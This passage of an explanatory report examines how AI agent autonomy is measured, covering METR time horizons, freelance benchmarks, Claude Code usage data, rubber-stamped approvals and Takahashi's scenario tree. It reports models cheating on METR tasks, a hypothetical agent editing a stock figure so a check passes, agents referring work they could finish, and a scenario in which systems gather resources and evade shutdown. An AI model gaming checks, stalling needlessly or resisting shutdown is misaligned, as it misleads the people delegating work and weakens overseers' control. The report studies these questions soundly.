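| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

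METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve fitting and lowered the figure to about 12 hours in March. The interval around the corrected estimate is still very wide. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test suite has few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and points instead to the raw results. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

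By May the suite was close to the limit of what it could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded in November with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that such capabilities had become harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has a horizon of about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to reporting by The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and the models did much worse on the update's tests of judgement, according to Newsroom America's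 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Forecasts have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. A working week, about 40 hours, is well above the January median and well below the March guess, though METR changed the tasks in between and Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

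### What a horizon leaves out

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can run by itself. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours might take an agent three. An agent could also run for a week and produce nothing useful. The time horizon thus differs from Takahashi's measure of autonomy, by which a thermostat is more autonomous than every language model.

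Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of the bicycle company's purchasing is like this, with about 100 short jobs a month. An agent that gets each one right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of a month without a mistake. For such work, reliability on short tasks and the ability to notice errors matter more than the 50% horizon. If the agent orders too few brake pads but finds the shortage in the next stock count, it may be able to fix the mistake without involving the owner.

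Very long projects may be easier to divide than short tasks. Cotra observes that several people couldn't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, while a month's work on an online shop divides fairly easily into a checkout page, an inventory panel and so on. Hardly any work is a single year-long task. If this is right, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents handing out work and others doing it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Still, if large projects can be divided this way, AI could run them long before its measured horizon reached a year.

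The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but horizons of very different lengths, and it expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The human times come from people new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who had maintained the bicycle company's stock software for five years might need only 20 minutes to fix a fault that took METR's contractors two hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon would have even odds of fixing it, but a fix would replace only 20 minutes of that person's work.

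### Doubts about the numbers

The formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one.

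On a flat stretch of the curve, a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably explains some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did, but they don't dispute the exponential trend. The best models passed 30 minutes in early 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain the growth since then.

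The 80% horizons are less reliable than the 50% ones. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so it can't fit the top and the bottom of the success curve separately. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledged that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. In a March note, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons to as much as double. A forum post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues instead that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long once the analysis allows for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Because these corrections are large and point in opposite directions, the published 80% horizons are too uncertain to plan around.

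The human times are uncertain as well. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Among the 31 longest tasks, it had timed people on only five. When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, who would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's use of newcomers, on the other hand, inflates the horizons, because newcomers take longer than an expert who knows the project.

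The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the growth rate would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors differed between short tasks and long ones. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, in which case the long tasks would be longer than they appear and the true growth would be faster.

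Cheating by the models is a more serious problem because it affects what counts as a success. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts (METR, 2026). R&D World reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

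Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for anyone who wants to delegate work. Suppose the owner of the bicycle company asks her agent to get the stock of brake pads above 50 sets, and it just edits the number in the stock system. A program that checked the system would record a success. As agents get better at passing such checks without doing the work, a long horizon becomes weaker evidence that someone could leave them alone.

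### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and game development. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects on which people judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about 21% each.

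GPT-6 Astra's two results seem inconsistent at first. Its time horizon is about 40 hours, but it succeeded at only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the median project took a freelancer about 11.5 hours. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6 again, Astra would have about a 75% chance of completing a project of that length. Some projects took much longer, but even at the average of about 29 hours the chance would be 57%.

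Much of the difference must come from the type of work. Developers can train models intensively on code because a program can check the result, and METR can test coding ability easily for the same reason. No program can check whether a drawing of a new shopfront looks right. How the work is judged also matters, even within software. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A client might still reject code that passes every test.

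Progress also looks different on the two scales, because a horizon can keep doubling while a percentage cannot exceed 100. An AI that improves steadily will score close to zero on the freelance projects for years, then rise quickly as it approaches the standard that clients expect. As a rough check, an AI that started at 2.5% in October 2025 and whose horizon doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 17% by November 2026, with β at 0.6. The best actual score was 41.3%. The Remote Labor Index therefore suggests that AI started from a much lower level outside METR's tasks, but gives no sign that progress is slower there.

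Data from inside the AI companies also suggest shorter horizons than METR's trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared that trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on the work their own staff give to AI. Faisal reports the resulting 80% horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR did not measure these longer horizons itself; Naam derived them from the models' scores on a general capability index. Some of the tasks that employees assign may also be impossible for anyone. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 30.

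*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. This test is harsher than the Remote Labor Index because Epoch's staff know exactly what they want, and much of it isn't in the instructions.

For Takahashi's question, the freelance projects are probably the better guide to how much of the economy agents could take over soon, and METR's horizon to how fast that share might grow. Neither score shows whether an agent can tell when it is about to fail. Two agents that each succeed at half of their week-long tasks would have the same horizon, but one that asks for help with the other half is far more useful than one that hands in all of them with equal confidence.

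## How much autonomy people actually grant

METR tests each AI alone, but at work people interrupt agents, refuse them permission and answer their questions. The same model might run for an hour in one office and stop for approval every minute in another. Researchers have to study agents in use to find out how much autonomy they exercise.

One simple measure is the human intervention rate, which Lassiter and Bent include in their survey of agent metrics. It is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to intervene, for example to approve or undo an action. Of the bicycle company's 100 monthly orders, the owner has to approve 30 large ones, and the agent brings her another 15 that it cannot complete, so the rate is 45%. The rate can also be calculated per step. If each order takes eight steps, the owner intervenes in 45 of 800 steps, or just under 6%. Vendors who want an agent to look independent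 therefore have a reason to report the rate per step.

### Records from Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use drew some of its data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest came from the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. There the researchers saw only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending an email, and they sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept them from reading customers' transcripts, so they had Claude classify the data and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

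For Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of turns, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops for any reason. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that newcomers lowered the figure, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

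People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. At the time of Anthropic's study, it asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they stop approving every step and start watching for trouble, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop. That is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows that somebody was watching that turn, but it is little evidence of whether anyone was watching the other 91%.

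Claude also stops by itself to ask for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. The bicycle company's agent probably does this too. It refers 15 orders a month to the owner, although it failed at only ten of 100 in the trial, so it could likely have completed at least five of those 15 alone.

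Most of the actions in the API sample carried little risk. Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The risk score for trading seems low, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

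### Later figures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, with about five for novices and 12 for people who knew the subject well.

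*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) independently collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted almost an hour, so very long turns are not just a product of how Anthropic counts them. But agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, and users pushed back in nearly half of all turns, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure, so supervision looked rougher than in Anthropic's data. About 69% of the *SWE-chat* data came from Claude Code, so the difference probably has less to do with the agent than with the users, who were early adopters working in public, or with how each team classified turns.

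Since then, Claude Code has stopped asking users to approve each action by default. Anthropic made the change in August on its individual and team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Before that, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off. An automated check now allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Many users have therefore given their agents more autonomy without having to make a choice.

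### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic claims there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that the length of the longest turns grew smoothly even as the company released new models. If better models had caused the growth, turn length should have jumped with each release. Steady growth looks more like people slowly learning to trust models that were already good enough.

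But people also take on new kinds of work gradually. Between October and April, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and Anthropic estimates that the value of the average session rose by 27%. Bigger jobs lead to longer turns even if users trust the model no more than before. The chart also plots seven-day averages, which accounts for some of its smoothness.

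The study also compares turn length with METR's time horizon. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, while the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the time horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, while turn length is how long Claude works. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, which is close to the length of the 99.9th-percentile turn.

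Users also want better than even odds of success. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6 as before, a model with a five-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about an hour or less. Claude would finish an hour-long task in under ten minutes at that speed, so by this standard the longest turns already go beyond what the model does reliably. The 45-second median isn't good evidence that people hold their agents back either, because most requests are small, such as an owner asking her agent to buy brake pads.

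From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff evidently could intervene less without getting worse results. But if the models improved over those months, the autonomy they exercised may only have kept pace with their ability, which would leave no overhang.

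The company also sells Claude and earns more if customers leave it running for longer. The study describes its limits fairly openly, but outsiders cannot check the private logs it uses.

A better test would be to loosen the controls and see what goes wrong, and the August figures come closest to that. In sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ, and auto mode replaces the human check with an automated one instead of removing it. Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that when agents wrote practically all the code, it introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves.

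An overhang therefore seems likely for routine, reversible steps in programming, where human approval seems to catch little, though nobody has measured its size. There is much less evidence for other kinds of work, since software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort, so people may reasonably be slower to give agents autonomy.

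### Inspecting the code

Usage logs belong to the companies that sell agents, but anyone can read the code of an open-source agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rates ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for assembling agents, from their code, without running them. It scores each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes cover impact, meaning the actions the system can take and the environment it runs in. The other three cover oversight, meaning how freely the system's component agents interact, when it consults a human, and how well people can observe it. Some of these attributes are easy to score from the code. For instance, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only when it is about to finish, or never.

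Eight of the ten applications got the highest rating for actions, and seven got it for working without a human. The method is cheap, and it is safe because the agent never runs. But agreement between the raters was 0.64 overall and only 0.30 on actions, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Reading the code can also be misleading, since one agent may talk to a human while its sub-agents do most of the work unsupervised. In the bicycle company's software, an inspector would find the €500 limit but not how many orders fall below it.

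*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) took a related approach on a much larger scale, classifying 177,436 public tools that developers can connect to agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending payments, rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads. Agents evidently have more agency in Feng and colleagues' sense, meaning that they can do more than before. But Stein points out that autonomy depends on how people configure the system, not on its tools, so this trend doesn't show that people supervise agents less.

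### The least help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues argue that an evaluation of autonomy should measure how much human involvement an agent needs to succeed. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user is available to help. The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent alone. If the agent passes, it is at level 5, where the user only observes. If it fails, the user gives the help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections, and the agent tries again. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes, and the evaluator uses the record of that help to assign its level.

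Suppose the owner of the bicycle company tests her purchasing agent on 100 past orders. If she leaves the €500 limit on, the 30 large orders will stall in the first round, however good the agent is, because nobody is there to approve them. So she turns it off and gets these results.

| Round | The owner's help | Orders right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90 |
| 2 | Approves or rejects orders and supplies missing passwords | 95 |
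| 3 | Also gives advice, such as which substitute brands are acceptable | 98 |
| 4 | Also edits orders and takes over the hardest ones | 100 |

The agent is at level 5 with a pass mark of 90, level 4 with 95, level 3 with 98, and level 2 with 99. The owner should choose the pass mark based on how much a mistake would cost her, so she might reasonably treat the agent as level 5 for inner tubes and level 3 for frames.

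The €500 limit also reveals a problem with the method. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision, but the first round tests only unaided ability if the limit is off. Turning the limit on makes the test capture the design, and the agent then cannot reach level 5 with any pass mark above 70. An evaluator who publishes a level would need to report both the pass mark and the restrictions in force. The test also assumes that the helper pays attention and knows the answers, which may not be true of the owner on a busy Saturday.

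### What products allow

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same five levels to describe 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. Chat assistants usually operate at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents reach levels 4 and 5, and users often cannot steer them during a task. ChatGPT Agent, a chat product that can also use websites, asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continues on its own once started. In workplace software, people are closely involved while they design an agent, at levels 1 and 2. The finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a database change alone may trigger it.

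These levels describe what the most capable version of each product allows, not how customers use it. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and demos and did no experimental testing. They included only agents at level 2 or above, so the Index does not measure what share of all AI products is highly autonomous. Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that run autonomously have none. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that 13 agents show "frontier levels of autonomy" and that developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

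### Approvals nobody reads

A usage log records an approval the same way whether or not the person read the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also used the result to promote its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the decline during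 a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

Logs can also miss some supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers did some of their oversight before the agent started, by setting restrictions or planning the work with it, and a count of interruptions would leave this out. But some developers took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and a log could easily record that as a review. Anthropic's session data also exclude agents that run in the background with no user present, which may well be the most autonomous.

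If the owner of the bicycle company approves her 30 large orders without reading them, her agent in effect makes 85 purchases a month by itself instead of 55, and the order log looks the same.

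## The argument that autonomy decides which future follows

The owner of the bicycle company could switch off her purchasing agent tomorrow and order the brake pads herself. Takahashi expects people to lose that option in practice once autonomous agents run much of society. He bases this on a few assumptions about how technology develops and a tree of possible futures, in which autonomy determines whether AI stays capped or spreads almost everywhere. He wanted to find where the futures diverge, so he doesn't estimate how likely each one is or when it might arrive.

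### Assumptions and scenarios

Takahashi assumes that people will eventually build any technology that physics allows, if they put in enough resources. He also assumes that some organisation will build whatever promises a good return, although some inventions may require earlier ones, as the telephone required the microphone. New technology then spreads at a steady rate until competitors share it, and differences in power between them even out over time. He makes an exception for chance, since a lucky agent might make a temporary lead permanent.

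These assumptions already favour a world of many agents over a world with one ruler. If inventions spread and leads fade, an AI needs unusual luck or speed to stay far ahead. The assumptions also imply that refusing to build a technology rarely stops it, because a company that expects to profit from it will build it even if most others refuse.

Takahashi's four scenarios differ in how far AI develops before something stops it. In the ecosystem scenario, agents stop improving before any could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The behaviour of the whole network becomes unpredictable once the agents, or the links between them, are complex enough. In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage remains possible, so terrorism or a shift in power could still lead to the singleton scenario.

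Takahashi took the singleton and multipolar scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The ecosystem scenario comes from Japan. Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* traces it to a 2017 interview with the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa. In the abstract of his 2018 paper, Takahashi called it the "ecological" scenario and described its agents as "practically unstoppable".

### The tree

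The tree starts in the present, and at its first fork AI either stays under the upper bound or exceeds it. Takahashi describes two ways AI could exceed it, and AI stays under the bound only if both fail. People might design a machine with human-like cognition directly. If that proves too hard, they might still design a cruder machine that can improve its own structure, and its successors might go beyond human intelligence.

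At this point, the degree of autonomy determines whether the upper-bound or the ecosystem scenario follows. Five other constraints, including those involving self-improvement, energy and the speed of light, then determine whether the result is an ecosystem, a multipolar world or a singleton.

The last three scenarios overlap. Takahashi thinks an ecosystem could consist of agents below, at or above the human level, and that the multipolar scenario could count as an ecosystem of superintelligences, one of which might still take over. He draws the first division, between capped AI and everything else, more sharply.

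### Five premises

Takahashi does not number his steps, but his route from autonomy to the ecosystem has five premises:

1. Physics does not forbid machines with human-level autonomy.
2. People can build such machines at a realistic cost.
3. A machine is more useful the longer it can act without direction, so people will keep pursuing autonomy.
4. Autonomous machines will spread to nearly every domain of society.
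5. Agents will come to depend on one another, and people on them, until nobody can in practice switch them off.

Takahashi originally made premise 3 conditional. He wrote that if people measure a machine's usefulness by how long it can act without directions, they will pursue autonomy as long as the costs are reasonable. In a later paper, *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation*, he argues more directly that an automated device is more valuable the less often and the less directly people have to instruct it. Cruise control is more useful than working the pedals, and a car that needs only a destination is more useful still. The example assumes that the car drives well, since a passenger who still had to watch the road would gain much less from it.

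Each premise could turn out to be false, and different evidence would count against each.

| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics | A demonstration that human judgement depends on a physical process no engineered device can reproduce |
| 2. Cost | Time horizons that stop growing for many years while spending on AI keeps rising, or agents that go on costing more than the people they would replace |
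| 3. Usefulness | Buyers who could safely leave an agent alone but keep paying staff to supervise it |
| 4. Spread | Agents that remain common in programming and rare elsewhere, long after they can do the other work |
| 5. Dependence | Organisations that switch off their agents for a month and lose little |

The ecosystem follows only if all five premises hold. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of the ecosystem is about 59%. What happens otherwise depends on which premise fails. If machines with human-level autonomy are physically impossible or far too expensive, AI stays under the upper bound, unless self-improvement gets it past. But if people prefer to supervise their agents, keep them out of most domains, or can easily do without them, AI is able to act alone and there is still no ecosystem, an outcome for which Takahashi has no scenario.

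### Whether physics allows it

Takahashi's case for premise 1 starts from the brain. Brains perceive, judge and act, so some physical objects can evidently do these things. If the mind is a product of physical processes, as materialists believe, then a machine that performed the same computations as the brain's neurons would have the same cognitive abilities.

Takahashi then checks whether such a machine would need an impossible amount of energy. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2, where k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. He puts the unavoidable energy loss for a low-precision arithmetic operation at roughly 10⁻¹⁸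 joules, a thousandth as much.

The margin is wider than that. Takahashi assumes that an operation at 10-bit precision erases between 10 and about 33 bits (10 × log₂ 10). Multiplying by the Landauer limit gives a minimum of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the brain uses at least 10,000 times the minimum. The estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations is rough, but even if the brain performed a hundred times as many, the energy per calculation would still be well above the minimum.

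Real computers are much further from the limit than an ideal device. Takahashi puts the energy of one switching in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, so the energy the brain uses for one calculation would power only 100 switchings. This doesn't threaten premise 1, because a machine that drew 10 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as the brain, would be no less autonomous, although its electricity bill would matter to premise 2.

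One objection is that copying the brain's computations might not be enough, because human cognition also develops through having a body and interacting with the world. Takahashi accepts that researchers have not settled how much this contributes. But if a machine needs a body and years of experience, the laws of physics allow those too.

Another objection is that the mind is more than computation. This may be a good reason to doubt that a machine could be conscious, but premise 1 is about what machines can do. A purchasing agent that notices a shortage, picks a supplier and places an order runs the whole cycle, whether or not it experiences anything. Waymo's cars already run the cycle in city traffic, and A-Lab runs it in materials research. Physics therefore allows autonomy over a limited range of situations, and the only open question is whether there are kinds of human judgement that no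 machine could exercise.

Nobody has identified a physical law that prevents machines from matching people. Growiec (2025) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that no physical law prevents matter from performing more advanced computations than human brains do. That is a stronger claim than premise 1, which requires only that machines can match people. Premise 1 is very probably true, but it does little to show that anyone will build such a machine. Physics allows many machines that nobody will ever build, and Takahashi himself says it is unclear whether this one is affordable.

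### Two meanings of the upper bound

Takahashi describes the upper bound both as a limit that keeps cognition below the human level and as a lasting need for human instruction. An AI can meet either description without meeting the other.

| | Needs human instruction | Works without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Below human cognition** | Upper bound by both definitions | Upper bound by cognition only |
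| **At or above human cognition** | Upper bound by instruction only | Past the upper bound |

Takahashi's later paper has examples of both mixed cases. He grades AI for science from level 0, where a computer only executes a program, to level 6, where a system chooses its own research aims, and he stresses that a system's level is independent of its performance. His low-performance example at level 6 is an artificial cell that doesn't yet exist. Engineers would give it genetic circuits capable of simple symbol processing, and by trial and error it would build a representation of its surroundings that helped it survive. It would do this without anyone instructing it, though it would be far less intelligent than a person.

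Go programs that beat human champions are only at level 1. They search a closed set of possible moves, using a measure of success that people gave them. They surpass every human expert at Go but do nothing until someone gives them a game to play.

The two definitions overlap in practice, because an AI that copes badly with unusual situations will often have to ask for help. A cognitive limit might well amount to a limit on autonomy when an AI runs a whole company, but it need not when the AI drives a taxi or buys brake pads.

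This causes a problem in the tree, because an ecosystem could consist of such limited agents. For example, millions of purchasing, delivery and driving agents could together keep the shops stocked, even if none of them could pass for a competent person outside its own job. If the upper bound is a limit on cognition, this world belongs to both scenarios, although the tree is supposed to separate them. The definition based on instruction avoids the contradiction and is also the one that fits his account of the fork.

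The choice of definition affects what counts as evidence. An AI that beats experts on a difficult exam is evidence against a cognitive upper bound, but it may still have needed a person to set the problem, supply the files and decide what to do with the answer. Another AI could fail the same exam and still be good enough to run a warehouse at night. Exams and similar tests are therefore fairly weak evidence of whether an ecosystem is coming.

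### Able but not allowed

Takahashi expects that once an autonomous system can be built, profit will make its use widespread. Widespread use, though, requires consent that building the system doesn't. One willing company can build an autonomous medical agent, but regulators, insurers and hospitals all have to allow it before it can treat patients across a country.

Takahashi's later paper gives MYCIN as an example of this problem. Stanford researchers developed the system in the 1970s to plan antibiotic treatment for blood infections. It was right 65% of the time, more often than doctors who didn't specialise in bacterial infections but less often than specialists, who were right 80% of the time. Takahashi thinks it was good enough to consider for practical use, since a specialist isn't always available. He says hospitals did not adopt it because an AI cannot take responsibility for a wrong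 diagnosis.

MYCIN only suggested treatments to doctors, and some people doubted how well its fixed rules would work for real patients. But if liability can keep an advisory system out of hospitals, it can presumably also keep out one that prescribes on its own.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) treats what AI can do and what people let it do as separate uncertainties. It describes five scenarios for officials to test their policies against, and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The capability score covers how general and autonomous AI systems are, while the adoption score covers how widely people use them and how much autonomy they give them.

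| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Autonomy granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Often limited |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Often significant, mainly in digital industries |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Limited, with people in the loop for most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | Significant, with people out of the loop for most cognitive tasks |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Significant, with people approving major decisions in name only |

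The AI in Augmented Growth and the AI in Transformation Economy have nearly the same abilities. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does. Given high-level direction, it completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer.

In Augmented Growth, people stay in the loop for most tasks. They set strategy for teams of agents, review the results, deal with clients and colleagues, and limit what the agents can access and what they can do alone. Overall unemployment stays stable and real wages grow. In Transformation Economy, companies push people out of the loop. Agents carry out projects from start to finish, while people keep final approval of high-level strategy but overrule the AI less and less. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones.

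In these scenarios, the Government Office for Science describes people as "in the loop" wherever they keep meaningful oversight or decision-making authority, even if they don't approve every action. Someone who directs a team of agents and checks its finished work would count, although by the stricter definition, which requires approval of every action, she might only be "on the loop". Even Augmented Growth therefore involves a good deal of autonomy.

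The two scenarios also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Computing power is scarce in Augmented Growth, so companies can't use AI everywhere they would allow it. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker costs much less than a person, and competition from faster firms leads others to accept the legal risks. Still, social and legal considerations are among the stated reasons people stay in the loop in Augmented Growth, so at least part of the difference depends on what people allow.

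Takahashi could reply that Augmented Growth is only a delay, since he was writing about the fairly distant future and the scenarios stop at 2030. The Government Office for Science concedes that by 2040 the reasons for keeping people in the loop may no longer apply to more and more occupations. If those reasons disappear within a few years, his tree needs no extra branch, but if they last for several decades, it should have one for capable but restricted AI, because a whole generation would live in that future.

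Slow Burn is the scenario in which ability and permission are both low. Progress slows after 2028, AI still struggles with open-ended tasks and sometimes needs a person's help, and legal, social and safety concerns limit what people let it do. Of the five scenarios, it is the closest to Takahashi's upper bound, but even its capability score of 1 means AI much better than that of 2026. AI still outperforms experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with a cognitive limit below the human level. The slowdown also may not be permanent, since a new type of model could end it.

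When both are low, it is hard to tell whether the rules or the agents' tendency to get stuck is holding AI back, and fixing only one might achieve little. Open Frontier helps to separate the two. Its AI is about as capable as Slow Burn's and still needs people's help, but businesses often give it significant access and autonomy. Productivity rises considerably, and operators occasionally lose control of their systems, some of which gather resources and evade shutdown.

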